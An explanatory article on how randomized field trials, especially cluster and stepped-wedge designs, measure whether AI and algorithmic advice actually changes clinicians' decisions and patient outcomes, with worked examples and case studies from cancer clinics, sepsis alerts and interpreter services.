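# Randomized field trials of AI advice: what they measure that accuracy tests miss

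## From correct advice to changed outcomes: how a field trial measures the difference

In a randomized field trial of AI advice, researchers give an AI system to some people at random, leave others to carry on as before, and compare what happens to the two groups as they do their real work or live their ordinary lives. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, counted 274 randomized trials of people working with an algorithm's help, 149 of which were medical. Similar experiments, called uplift studies, now inform decisions about whether an AI system is safe to release. They measure how much access to a system changes what people can do, often because researchers worry that the system could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*,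 interviewed 16 people who had experience running such studies.

Developers usually start by measuring a system's offline accuracy, which is much cheaper than running a field trial. Offline accuracy is how often the system is right on stored or written test cases, with nobody acting on its answers. A high score describes only the system, and Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that it gives little assurance of better results for the people whom the decisions affect. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) gives the example of an AI model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In past records, the model's recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the treatments clinicians had given. Yet clinicians who received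 AI advice made decisions of about the same quality as clinicians who worked without it.

### The chain from advice to outcome

A warning helps a patient only if the clinician would have made a mistake without it, the tool flags the mistake, the clinician sees the warning and acts on it, and the correction makes a difference to the patient. Offline accuracy measures only whether the tool flags the mistake.

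A tool can catch most errors but prevent a much smaller share of bad outcomes. Suppose, hypothetically, that a tool reads each treatment plan during 1,000 clinic visits and warns the clinician about possible errors. (Researchers in Kenya have run a trial of a language model that checks clinicians' notes in roughly this way.) Without the tool, the clinicians make 100 errors, and one in ten causes a bad outcome, so 10 patients are harmed. The tool catches 90 of the 100 errors. Clinicians read 60% of those 90 warnings, or 54, and act on half of the ones they read. That fixes 27 errors and prevents an average of 2.7 of the 10 bad outcomes.

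The tool also raises false alarms. In the 900 visits where the plan was right, it warns 45 times. Clinicians read 27 of these warnings and follow only a fifth of them, since many look odd. This still turns 5.4 correct plans into wrong ones, causing about 0.5 extra bad outcomes.

| Step | 100 visits with an error | 900 visits without an error |
|---|---|---|
| The tool warns | 90 | 45 |
| The clinician reads the warning | 54 | 27 |
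| The clinician acts on it | 27 errors fixed | 5.4 errors created |
| Change in bad outcomes | 2.7 fewer | 0.54 more |

On a test set, this tool would be right in 945 of 1,000 cases. In the clinic, it reduces errors from 100 to 78.4 and bad outcomes from 10 to 7.84. If the tool caught every error, the net reduction in bad outcomes would rise only from 2.16 to 2.46. If clinicians read 90% of the warnings, it would rise to 3.24 with the same model. If false alarms rose from 45 to 225, a quarter of the correct visits, they would cancel the benefit.

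The arithmetic assumes that the same rates hold for every kind of error, which is unlikely. Clinicians may accept warnings about paperwork errors but reject warnings about mistaken diagnoses, in which case 27 corrections would avoid far fewer than 2.7 bad outcomes. Published figures for the separate links also vary so much that nobody could confidently fill in such a table for a real tool.

A correct prediction can fail to prevent a mistake if it arrives after the doctor already suspects the disease. The Epic Sepsis Model, a risk score from a large American supplier of electronic health records, illustrates this problem. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, citing figures from *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024).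 That fell to 63% when the model used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have picked up on the tests and treatments that doctors order when they already suspect sepsis, as Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains.

The measured rate of false alarms depends heavily on how one counts. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays with the second version of the Epic model. It reports a heavy burden of alerts and an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, meaning that the model would score a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it 82 to 92% of the time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports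 an area of 0.86 when each hospital stay counts once. But the model updates its score repeatedly during a stay. When each prediction counts separately, which is closer to what ward staff experience, the area drops to 0.62, with roughly 24 false alerts for every true one.

Most trials don't report whether anyone looks at the advice. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, found that clinicians took up such systems 34.2% of the time on average (95% confidence interval 23.2 to 47.1%). Only 12.4% of the otherwise eligible studies had reported uptake. Mirugwe notes that staff at one large health system with the Epic model acknowledged 13% of its alerts in 2023.

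How often clinicians act on the advice is harder to interpret, because ignoring a warning is sometimes right. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of the warnings that pop up when a doctor prescribes a drug. Across the studies, doctors overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of the warnings, and reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of those overrides appropriate. So when doctors rarely follow a tool's advice, the cause can be careless doctors or a poor tool. The form of the advice also seems to matter. According to *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a 2026 review, the tools with a clinical benefit tied their output to one action the clinician could take at once, such as looking again at a spot on the screen during a colonoscopy. Sepsis alerts, which need interpretation and then a response from a whole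 team, helped less consistently.

The chain is also a simplification because it assumes that people either accept or reject advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* describes a third possibility, "advice adaptation", in which clinicians incorporate the AI's output into their own reasoning and reach some other decision. A count of accepted warnings would miss this influence. A trial that compares final decisions or patients' health would capture the effect of the advice however clinicians used it.

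### Why researchers assign the tool by lot

Comparing clinicians who use a tool with those who do not is an unreliable way to find out whether it works, because the two groups tend to differ to begin with. Suppose that 60% of clinicians are careful and err in 6% of visits, while the other 40% are hurried and err in 16%, which gives the 10% error rate of the example. Suppose also that they all receive a tool that has no effect, and only the careful ones use it. Users err in 6% of visits and non-users in 16%, so the tool appears to prevent more than half of all errors. Comparing the clinic before and after the tool arrives is also unreliable, since staff, patients and guidelines change over the same months.

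Randomization deals with both problems. Researchers assign the tool at random, so the groups (the "arms" of the trial) differ at the start only by chance. The arms run at the same time, so outside changes affect both. People in the control arm work without the tool being tested, but they usually have other tools. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before they had Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so an estimate of Copilot's effect is always relative to what the control arm uses.

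Random assignment determines who receives a tool but not who uses it, so the careful clinicians can bias the comparison again if the analyst counts only those who opened the tool. In the example, they would err in 6% of visits, compared with 10% in the control arm, and the useless tool would again appear to reduce errors. This is the weakness of a per-protocol analysis, which includes only people who did what their arm prescribed. An intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone by assigned arm, whether or not they used the tool. In the example, it finds an error rate of 10% in both arms, correctly showing that the tool has no effect. It estimates the effect of providing the tool, including when warnings go unread, which is usually what a hospital needs to know when deciding whether to buy it. It can understate the tool's effect for those who use it. Researchers can estimate that effect from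 the intention-to-treat result and the rate of use, if they assume that the tool has no effect on clinicians who don't open it.

A confidence interval shows how much chance may have affected a trial's result. The procedure that produces a 95% interval would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) provides a template for stating results, in which a claim should name the population, the task, the access people were assigned, the estimated change with its interval, the alternative the control arm had, and the period. The claim should also state where the finding stops applying.

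### Process outcomes and final outcomes

A trial can measure process outcomes or final outcomes. A process outcome is what the adviser's user did, such as writing a correct treatment plan. A final outcome is the result the work is meant to achieve, such as patients recovering. Most people care about final outcomes, but most trials measure process outcomes, for a reason the invented clinic illustrates.

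If a trial has 3,000 visits in each arm and its results match the table's predictions exactly, the error rate falls from 10% to 7.84%. That difference of 2.16 percentage points has a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 3.6, which is clear evidence that the tool reduces errors. Bad outcomes fall from 10 to 7.84 per 1,000 visits, but the 95% interval runs from about 2.6 more to 6.9 fewer, so the trial cannot rule out that patients did slightly worse with the tool. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 2,700 visits per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the fall in errors, and close to 30,000 for the same chance of detecting the fall in bad outcomes.

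Real trials show the same pattern. In *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 randomized trials of AI in heart medicine. Twenty-two (71%) reported a significant benefit on their main measure, but that measure was mostly a step in the process of care, such as the time to read a scan. There is some evidence on final outcomes, with pooled trials of decision support based on medical images showing a 26% lower risk of major cardiac events (interval 4 to 42%). However, Ong and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low for every pooled outcome, and judged only seven of the 31 trials to be at low risk of bias.

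A better process does not guarantee a better result, either. *A digital health registry with clinical decision support* describes a trial in Palestinian clinics for pregnant women, where the software improved screening and management for anaemia, diabetes and high blood pressure but had no effect on adverse health outcomes at delivery. The same article cites a 2020 review of 122 trials of decision support, in which process measures improved by 5.8 percentage points and clinical endpoints by much less. Some of that gap is expected if only one error in ten matters. Some of it may also be because the software fixed the errors that mattered least, and a process measure alone cannot separate these explanations.

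Studies of AI advice often don't measure whether it changed outcomes. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviews 20 studies of AI that reads scans at the bedside or in small clinics. None of them measured patients' health, although several had enrolled thousands of people in working clinics.

### Randomizing clinicians instead of patients

In a drug trial, researchers randomly assign each patient to a treatment. Advice is harder to test this way because the doctor receives it but the patient has the outcome. If each visit is randomly assigned to have warnings on or off, the same doctor sees patients in both arms and can apply what they learned from the warnings to visits without them. After ten warnings correcting a drug dose, for example, a doctor may get the dose right on the eleventh visit, when the tool is off. If so, the control visits improve and the measured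 effect shrinks.

This is a form of contamination, which covers people in the control arm getting the tool as well as people learning from those who have it. (Paskov and colleagues keep the word for direct access and call the indirect kind spillover.)

Habits can also distort the result in ways other than dilution. Wang and Baiocchi split the effect of constant assistance at a given moment, τ, into two parts, so that τ = δ + Δ. The immediate effect, δ, is the effect of getting the help for the first time. The habituation effect, Δ, is the further change from having had it all along. A tool may start with a positive δ and then help less as users tire of the alerts or begin to agree with everything. They also define a skilling effect, which compares a person who loses the tool with someone who never had it. A negative value would be evidence of lost skill. Trials that switch the advice on and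 off at random between decisions mix these effects, and Wang and Baiocchi prove that the resulting estimate is biased whenever outcomes steadily rise or fall with past exposure. Only 51 of their 274 trials dealt with changing behaviour.

Raji and Liu make a similar argument about a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a computed risk score for defendants in even-numbered cases only. In one of their theoretical models, a judge starts to follow such scores only after seeing them in more than a fixed share of cases. If that share is 60% and the trial shows the score in half of cases, the judge would soon settle into ignoring it. The trial would then find almost no effect, although showing the score in every case would have changed many decisions. The team behind the Wisconsin trial tested for carry-over between cases and found none, but according to Wang and Baiocchi, it conceded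 that the test may have been too weak.

The usual remedy is a cluster randomized trial, which randomizes groups of patients, such as all those of one clinician, clinic or hospital. Each clinician then works either with or without the tool throughout the trial, or switches once. In a stepped-wedge trial, for example, every group starts without the tool, and the groups switch to it on different dates in random order. Randomizing whole clinics also keeps colleagues who work near each other in the same arm.

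Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, nevertheless advise researchers to use clusters only when necessary, and to keep them as small as possible. They point out that contamination predictably pulls the effect towards zero. Cluster randomization can introduce a less predictable bias. If staff choose participants after randomization and know which arm they are in, the two arms may end up with different kinds of patient. Trials of tools that detect disease are especially vulnerable, because a clinic with the tool may find milder cases. If the trial follows only diagnosed patients, their better health would then look like an effect of the tool.

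### What clustering costs

Patients of the same clinician resemble one another because they share a neighbourhood and a doctor's habits. Adding another patient of that clinician to a trial therefore provides less information than adding the first patient of a new one. The intracluster correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in an outcome that lies between clusters (here, each clinician's patients) rather than within them. At ρ = 0 the clusters make no difference, and at ρ = 1 everyone in a cluster has the same outcome.

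The cost follows from a short calculation. Let each patient's outcome have variance σ², and take the average over m patients in one cluster. If the patients were independent, that average would have variance σ²/m. But each patient's outcome also varies together with those of the other m − 1, by ρσ² for each pair, and adding these terms multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

This factor is the design effect. It multiplies the number of patients a cluster trial needs compared with a trial that randomizes patients individually. With m = 100 and a correlation of ρ = 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98. A cluster trial with 10,000 patients is then about as informative as an individually randomized trial with 3,360, so even this small correlation reduces the effective sample size by about two-thirds.

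In the invented clinic, the 3,000 visits in each arm might come from 30 clinicians with 100 visits each. At the same ρ, the interval around the 2.16-point fall in errors widens by a factor of √2.98 and runs from about 0.3 points worse to 4.6 points better. Because that interval includes zero, an analyst who ignored the clustering would report a reduction in errors that the data do not support.

Adding more patients per clinician will not fix the loss of precision from clustering. With k clusters of m patients each, the effective sample size is km divided by the design effect, and as m grows it approaches a limit of k/ρ, where ρ is the intraclass correlation. At ρ = 0.02, each cluster provides no more information than 50 independent patients would, however many patients it includes.

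| Clusters | Patients in each | Total patients | Effective sample at ρ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | about 3,360 |
| 100 | 200 | 20,000 | about 4,020 |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | about 6,710 |
| 100 | no limit | no limit | never above 5,000 |

Doubling the patients in each cluster adds about 660 to the effective sample, while doubling the clusters doubles it.

Researchers must also guess ρ before the trial starts, and too low a guess can leave the trial too small to detect a real effect. Guittet, Giraudeau and Ravaud (2005), in *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*, considered a trial with 15 clusters per arm, designed to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation. It needs 25 patients per cluster if ρ is 0.02 and 98 if ρ is 0.05. If ρ is 0.10, no number of patients per cluster is enough. If researchers can add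 clusters of 100 patients each, the trial needs 8, 15 or 28 clusters per arm for the same three values of ρ, which is expensive but possible. They warn that some trials that found no effect may have assumed too small a ρ.

Randomizing individual patients can require a smaller sample than randomizing clusters, even with some contamination. If a fifth of the control patients in effect receive the tool, the measured difference shrinks to 80% of its true size, and the trial needs 1/0.8², or about 1.6, times as many patients, compared with 2.98 times as many for clusters of 100. Contamination would have to reach about 42% of the control arm before clusters of 100 required fewer patients. This comparison assumes that contamination only dilutes the effect, which is often doubtful for advice that people absorb over months. Once clinicians in the control arm have learned from the tool, a larger sample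 cannot restore an unexposed control group.

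## Stepped-wedge trials in cancer clinics, sepsis care and interpreter services

Hospital managers who have decided to introduce a tool are often unwilling to keep it from half their clinics for a whole trial. In a stepped-wedge trial they don't have to, because every clinic gets the tool by the end, starting on a randomly assigned date.

Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, used this design to study serious illness conversations in the cancer clinics of the University of Pennsylvania Health System. These are structured talks about what patients understand of their illness and want from treatment. Most people with cancer die without a record of one, partly because oncologists correctly identify fewer than half of the patients who will die within 6 to 12 months. The trial tested whether clinicians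 held more of these conversations when they received a machine-learning algorithm's predictions of each patient's risk of dying within 180 days, along with reminders and reports on their own performance.

The trial covered nine clinics. Manz and colleagues merged the two smallest to make eight groups, and divided about 20 weeks of 2019 into five periods.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
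|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups 1 and 2 | – | tool | tool | tool | tool |
| Groups 3 and 4 | – | – | tool | tool | tool |
| Groups 5 and 6 | – | – | – | tool | tool |
| Groups 7 and 8 | – | – | – | – | tool |

Hospitals accept this design for both ethical and practical reasons. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues note in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (2021) that it is suitable when staff think it wrong to withhold a treatment entirely, or when the treatment can't be introduced everywhere at once. A small team can train a few wards at a time, and hospitals often introduce new systems gradually. The design can also randomize individuals instead of groups. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *New Podcast Episode Considers Impact of New Digital Technologies* (2026) describes a 24-week stepped-wedge trial in Wisconsin that randomized 66 clinicians to receive an AI scribe, which drafts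 visit notes.

### Separating the tool from the calendar

The staggered start has a cost. On average, the data from clinics with the tool come from later dates than the data from clinics without it, so anything else that changes over those months can look like an effect of the tool. (A company that released a new AI model to its customers in stages would face the same difficulty.)

Suppose three equal-sized groups start using the tool one after another over four periods, and the tool has no effect. The rate of bad outcomes still falls, from 10% to 9%, 8% and then 7%, perhaps because of a new guideline. Bold marks the periods when a group has the tool.

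| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | **9%** | **8%** | **7%** |
| Group B | 10% | 9% | **8%** | **7%** |
| Group C | 10% | 9% | 8% | **7%** |

The bad outcome rate averages 7.67% across the six cells with the tool and 9.33% across the six without it. An analyst who pooled the cells would report that the tool prevents 1.7 bad outcomes per 100 patients. Comparing groups within the same period correctly shows no effect. In period 2, group A has a rate of 9% with the tool, and groups B and C have the same rate without it. In period 3, all three groups have a rate of 8%. Periods 1 and 4 allow no such comparison, because no group has the tool in period 1 and every group has it in period 4.

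The standard analysis builds this correction into a model of each patient's outcome, Y:

Y = μ + cluster effect + period effect + θ × exposure + error

Here μ is the overall level. The cluster effect allows one clinic to have persistently better results than another, and the period effect covers changes that affect all clinics at the same time. Exposure is 1 if the clinic has the tool in that period and 0 if it does not, so θ is the effect of the tool. The error is the remaining variation between patients. In the example, the period effects are 0, −1, −2 and −3 points, and θ is zero. For yes-or-no outcomes such as death, analysts usually put the same terms into a model of the odds or the relative risk.

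The cluster effect matters as much as the period effect. In the Pennsylvania trial, the gastrointestinal clinic happened to switch early, so it supplied 5% of the visits without the tool and 20% of the visits with it. The myeloma clinic switched late and supplied 21% of the visits without the tool and 5% of those with it. If the analysis had ignored these imbalances, an ordinary difference between specialties could have been mistaken for an effect of the algorithm.

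The model still assumes that changes over time affect every cluster equally. If a clinic appoints an enthusiastic new director in the month it receives the tool, the estimate of the tool's effect will include the director's influence. Such coincidences should average out across many clusters, but in the Pennsylvania trial only two groups switched at each step.

### Predictions and nudges in the cancer clinics

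Every Thursday, the algorithm calculated a risk for each patient with an appointment in the following week. Each clinician then received an email showing how many serious illness conversations they had held in the past four weeks and how that compared with their colleagues. The email linked to a list of up to six patients with the highest predicted risk, leaving out anyone below 10%. On the morning of a listed patient's visit, the clinician also received a text message suggesting a conversation, unless they had opted out for that patient.

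The trial included 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients, who made 26,059 visits. Manz and colleagues found that clinicians held and recorded a conversation in 1.3% of visits without the tool and 4.6% of visits with it, an adjusted difference of 3.3 percentage points (95% interval 2.3 to 4.5). Among patients whom the algorithm rated as high risk, the rate rose from 3.6% to 15.2%, an adjusted difference of 11.6 points (8.2 to 15.5). The algorithm also ran silently in clinics that had not yet switched, so the researchers could identify high-risk patients there for comparison. The adjusted differences match the raw ones to one decimal place, so it is hard to tell from them how much the correction for time mattered.

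It is hard to tell how much of this increase came from the predictions, because clinicians received the risk list, the new email and the text messages as one package. Manz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of these parts, but they suspect that the texts, which arrived by default, had the largest effect. For about a year before the trial, clinicians had received weekly emails comparing their conversation rate with their colleagues', and these continued until their clinic switched to the new package. The trial therefore compares an old set of nudges with a new set that included predictions.

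Conversations also increased among patients whom the algorithm did not flag, even though clinicians received no texts about them. They rose from 78 in 10,045 visits (0.8%) to 328 in 11,890 (2.8%), a 3.6-fold increase, compared with a 4.2-fold increase among flagged patients. If the control rates had stayed constant, the tool would have led to about 232 extra conversations with flagged patients and about 236 with unflagged ones. The emails may explain the increase among unflagged patients, since they counted conversations with all patients. Manz and colleagues suggest instead that clinicians got used to thinking about mortality, in which case the predictions would have contributed to that increase too.

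*Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* reports on a later trial in the same field, which enrolled 4,450 high-risk patients and combined nudges to clinicians with nudges to patients. Together the nudges brought a marginal improvement over an active control (a ratio of hazard ratios of 1.55). But according to the trial's protocol, *Behavioral economic implementation strategies to improve serious illness communication*, an algorithm selected the patients throughout, so the result concerns the value of extra nudges. To measure the value of the prediction, researchers would have to send the same emails and texts in both arms but select patients with the algorithm in one arm and by, say, cancer stage in the other.

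### Effects that grow or fade

The standard model has a single treatment effect, θ, so it assumes that the tool has its full effect in the first period after a clinic switches and keeps it from then on. AI advice may well violate this assumption, because clinicians need time to learn a tool and can tire of its alerts, the habituation effect that Wang and Baiocchi describe.

Kenny and colleagues proved that when the effect varies, the model can return something much worse than an average of the effects. This time, the three groups have a background rate that stays at 10%, and the tool works, but slowly. It has no effect in a group's first period of use, prevents 1 bad outcome per 100 patients in the second, and prevents 4 in the third.

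| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | **10%** | **9%** | **6%** |
| Group B | 10% | 10% | **10%** | **9%** |
| Group C | 10% | 10% | 10% | **10%** |

Although the tool never harms anyone, under typical conditions the standard model would estimate that it raises the rate of bad outcomes by 0.7 points.

The error arises mostly when group C switches, between periods 3 and 4. The model estimates what would have happened to group C without the tool from the change in groups A and B over the same time. Their rates fall by 3 points and 1 point, because the tool is starting to work there. Because θ is constant, the model cannot attribute this fall to the tool and counts it as part of a general improvement. Group C receives the tool but does not improve with the others, so the tool appears to do harm.

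Kenny and colleagues show that the model's estimate is, on average, a weighted sum of the true effects in the first, second and later periods of use. The weights add up to 1, but some can be negative. They depend on the number of steps and on

φ = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n),

where τ² is the variance between clusters, σ² is the variance between patients within a cluster, and n is the number of patients per cluster in each period. If the intracluster correlation is 0.05, then φ is 0.34 with 10 patients and 0.72 with 50. Whenever φ is above zero, the longest exposure has a negative weight.

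For three groups and φ = 0.5, their formula gives weights of 1.07, 0.14 and −0.21. The slow tool's estimated benefit is then 0 × 1.07 + 1 × 0.14 − 4 × 0.21, or about −0.7 points. A tool with the reverse pattern, which prevents 4 bad outcomes per 100 patients at first, then 1, then none, would get an estimate of 4.4. That is higher than its largest actual benefit, and a hospital that bought the tool based on this estimate would soon get no benefit from it.

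The same formula helps interpret the Pennsylvania trial, in which Manz and colleagues gave each group of clinics its own fixed level, corresponding to φ = 1. For a balanced trial with four steps and a continuous outcome, the weights would be 1.0, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2. The Pennsylvania trial was unbalanced and had a yes-or-no outcome, so these weights are approximate, but they suggest that the estimate mainly reflects each clinic's first month with the tool.

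Researchers can allow for a changing effect by estimating it separately for each period of use and then averaging the estimates, as Kenny and colleagues recommend. *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions* (2025) extends their analysis to trials of several tools at once and applies it to a trial of predictions and nudges in electronic health records. Researchers can also use longer periods, choose an outcome that responds quickly, or discard the data from just after each switch. All of these methods have drawbacks. For example, the separate estimates are less precise, and discarding data makes the trial smaller.

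### The later results on end-of-life treatment

Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, followed the clinics for 40 weeks, by which time the trial included 20,506 patients. With the tool, clinicians held serious illness conversations in 13.5% of visits by high-risk patients, compared with 3.4% without it. The rate rose as clinics adopted the tool, then levelled off. Clinicians showed no sign of returning to their old habits, but by then every clinic had the tool, so there was no comparison group.

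For high-risk patients, the raw figures give an odds ratio of 4.5, but adjusting for clinic and period lowered it to 2.62 (interval 1.84 to 3.72). Part of the raw increase may therefore have come from changes over time or the mix of clinics. It is also possible that the effect grew with use and the model understated it, for the reason just given.

The follow-up also measured treatment near the end of life, which is closer to a final outcome. Among patients who died, 10.4% of those last seen without the tool had received chemotherapy or a checkpoint inhibitor (a drug that helps the immune system attack cancer) in their last 14 days, compared with 7.5% of those last seen with it. Doctors generally think treatment that late does little good, so a reduction would be welcome. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.25 (0.11 to 0.57), which would be a very large effect.

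There are reasons to doubt that number. The raw odds ratio is only about 0.70, so most of the apparent effect comes from the statistical adjustment, and the comparison rests on just 24 patients who had late treatment in the control periods. The adjusted odds ratio for all patients is also lower than the ratio in either subgroup, 0.37 for high-risk patients and 0.84 for the rest. That can happen in this kind of statistical model, but it suggests an unstable estimate. Deaths in hospital, stays in intensive care, enrolment in hospice and the length of hospice stays did not clearly change. The evidence that the tool led to more conversations is much stronger than the evidence that the conversations changed how patients died.

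### Sepsis alerts during a pandemic

The SCREEN trial tested electronic sepsis alerts in five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. The alerts used a fixed rule, not machine learning, and fired when a patient showed at least two of three warning signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and a changed mental state. Testing them posed the same problem as testing an AI alert. The trial was much larger than the one in Pennsylvania, and its main outcome was deaths.

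*Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* (Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. Researchers randomized 45 wards to nine switching dates, five wards at a time, over ten two-month periods. The software generated the same alerts on every ward but hid them from staff until the ward switched, after which they appeared on screen and on a device carried by the nurse in charge. As in Pennsylvania, the tool was introduced alongside other changes. Staff received training before their ward switched, and managers could see on a dashboard how quickly nurses and doctors acknowledged each alert, with targets of 15 and 30 minutes.

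Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises intensive care trials, gives the results that Arabi and colleagues published in the medical journal JAMA in 2025. Before adjustment, 3.2% of 29,442 patients on wards with visible alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of 30,613 patients on wards with hidden alerts. After adjustment, the alerts reduced the risk of death by 15% (relative risk 0.85, interval 0.77 to 0.93). By this estimate, one fewer patient died for every 206 screened.

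*Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really*, a physician's essay in Sensible Medicine, dismisses the benefit as minuscule based on a raw difference of 0.1 percentage points, which is the wrong figure to use. It points towards slightly more deaths with the alert, and like the 1.7 points in the worked example, it mixes the alert's effect with changes over time. Most of the patients on wards with visible alerts came later, during the pandemic. On admission, 11.8% of them had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of the control patients, and 22.7% had weakened immune systems, compared with 15.8%. More of them would be expected to die, so nearly equal raw death rates are compatible with a real benefit.

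The whole benefit then depends on the model's estimate of what the pandemic would have done to those wards without alerts. COVID-19 came in waves and affected some wards far more than others, but the standard model assumes that every ward shares the same period effect. Arabi and colleagues planned to adjust for whether a ward had been set aside for COVID-19 patients, and to exclude wards during any time they served as intensive care units. They also planned to treat the periods as random effects, which pulls each period's estimate towards a common average and can leave part of a time trend in the tool's estimated effect. If mortality was mostly higher in later periods, this would have hidden some of the benefit, but because COVID-19 came in waves, the direction of the bias is hard to guess.

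The changes in care also seem small for such a large effect on deaths. Alerts fired for 14.6% of patients on the wards where staff could see them. Of these patients, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours, compared with 6.8% of the patients with hidden alerts, and 80.8% started new antibiotics during their stay, compared with 72.2%. Taken at face value, these differences mean that about 1.1 more patients per 100 admissions received fluids and 1.3 more received antibiotics, while the estimated reduction in deaths is about 0.5 per 100. Even if no patient received both, the additional treatment would have to save the lives of one in five patients who received it. Earlier treatment prompted by the alerts may also have helped some patients, which these counts would miss.

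Other outcomes got worse. Staff called the resuscitation team more often on wards with visible alerts (adjusted odds ratio 1.24), and more patients started dialysis (1.20) or caught *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotics (1.30). Heavier antibiotic use could explain the extra infections. The increase in resuscitation calls is odder, since fewer patients died. Staff may have called for help earlier, or the adjustment may not have fully removed the effects of the pandemic.

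SCREEN's randomization was sound, and its result is still the best available evidence that a ward alert of this kind might save lives. But the result would have depended much less on the statistical model if half the wards had used the alert and the other half had not, through the same waves of COVID-19.

### A prompt for interpreters

At the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, only 14 to 16% of inpatients who preferred a language other than English saw an interpreter in person. *Harnessing health information technology to promote equitable care* (Strechen, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial meant to raise that share among the patients with the most complex needs. An algorithm scored the complexity of each patient's case from a machine-learned score for palliative care needs, the length of stay and other records. Every weekday at 7 a.m., a human operator checked the ranked list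 and sent it to the interpreters' office. A coordinator there sent the patient's nurse a chat message explaining how to book an interpreter. The 35 hospital units switched to this system in random order, seven every 60 days.

Barwise, Strechen and colleagues (2026) did not find a clear effect in *Improving In-person Interpreter Utilization in Complex Care*. The main outcome was whether a patient saw an interpreter in person at all. They report an odds ratio and interval "close to > 1" for this outcome, which suggests a possible benefit but does not establish one. The secondary outcome was the time until the first interpreter visit. Patients on units with the system received an interpreter at practically the same pace as other patients, with a hazard ratio of 1.02 (interval 0.81 to 1.29). A hazard ratio of 1 means that, at any given moment, patients still waiting are equally likely to get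 an interpreter in both arms.

The interval includes both a modest benefit and a modest harm. The trial included 1,421 admissions, but Strechen and colleagues had based their calculations on 12 clusters of 500 to 700 patients each, or at least 6,000 in total. Even with that many, they expected an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the system raised the odds of seeing an interpreter by 50%. Barwise and colleagues call for a larger trial at several hospitals.

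The design of the system may also explain the result. Even a perfect ranking of patients would have changed nothing unless the nurse read the message, called the office and agreed on a time, and an interpreter for that language was free. The standard message was easy to ignore because it invited the nurse to get in touch about an interpreter without saying why this patient needed one. The oncologists in Pennsylvania, by contrast, could hold the conversation themselves and received a weekly count of how many they had held.

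An earlier trial at the same hospitals makes it less likely that the software was at fault. *Improving time to palliative care review with predictive modeling* describes a stepped-wedge trial that used the same program, Control Tower, to find patients who might need palliative care. CAPC's summary of the results, *Effect of an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Tool on Palliative Care Referral*, reports that palliative care consultations increased and hospitalizations fell. The hospital had built the tool into the work of a palliative care service, whereas in the interpreter trial the list had to pass through a coordinator to a nurse with many other duties. The contrast in results fits the idea that a prediction helps most when it goes to the people who can act on it, though it could have many other causes.

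### When a parallel cluster trial is better

In a parallel cluster trial, half of the clusters receive the tool on the same date and the other half go without it until the end. Strechen and colleagues repeat the common argument that a stepped-wedge trial usually has more statistical power because each cluster serves as its own control. This is true if the parallel trial collects no data before the tool arrives. If it does collect such data, its clusters can also serve as their own controls, and most of the advantage disappears.

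The table shows how many groups a parallel trial would need to match the precision of eight groups in the five-period Pennsylvania layout. It uses the standard model and rounds up to whole groups.

| φ | Stepped wedge | Parallel, tool starts in period 3 | Parallel, tool starts in period 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 9 | 16 |
| 0.72 | 8 | 10 | 35 |

With two periods of baseline data, the parallel trial needs at most two more groups. For SCREEN, Arabi and colleagues assumed an intracluster correlation of 0.22 and 145 patients per ward per period, which makes φ almost 1. A parallel trial with ten months of baseline data would then have needed about 59 wards instead of 45.

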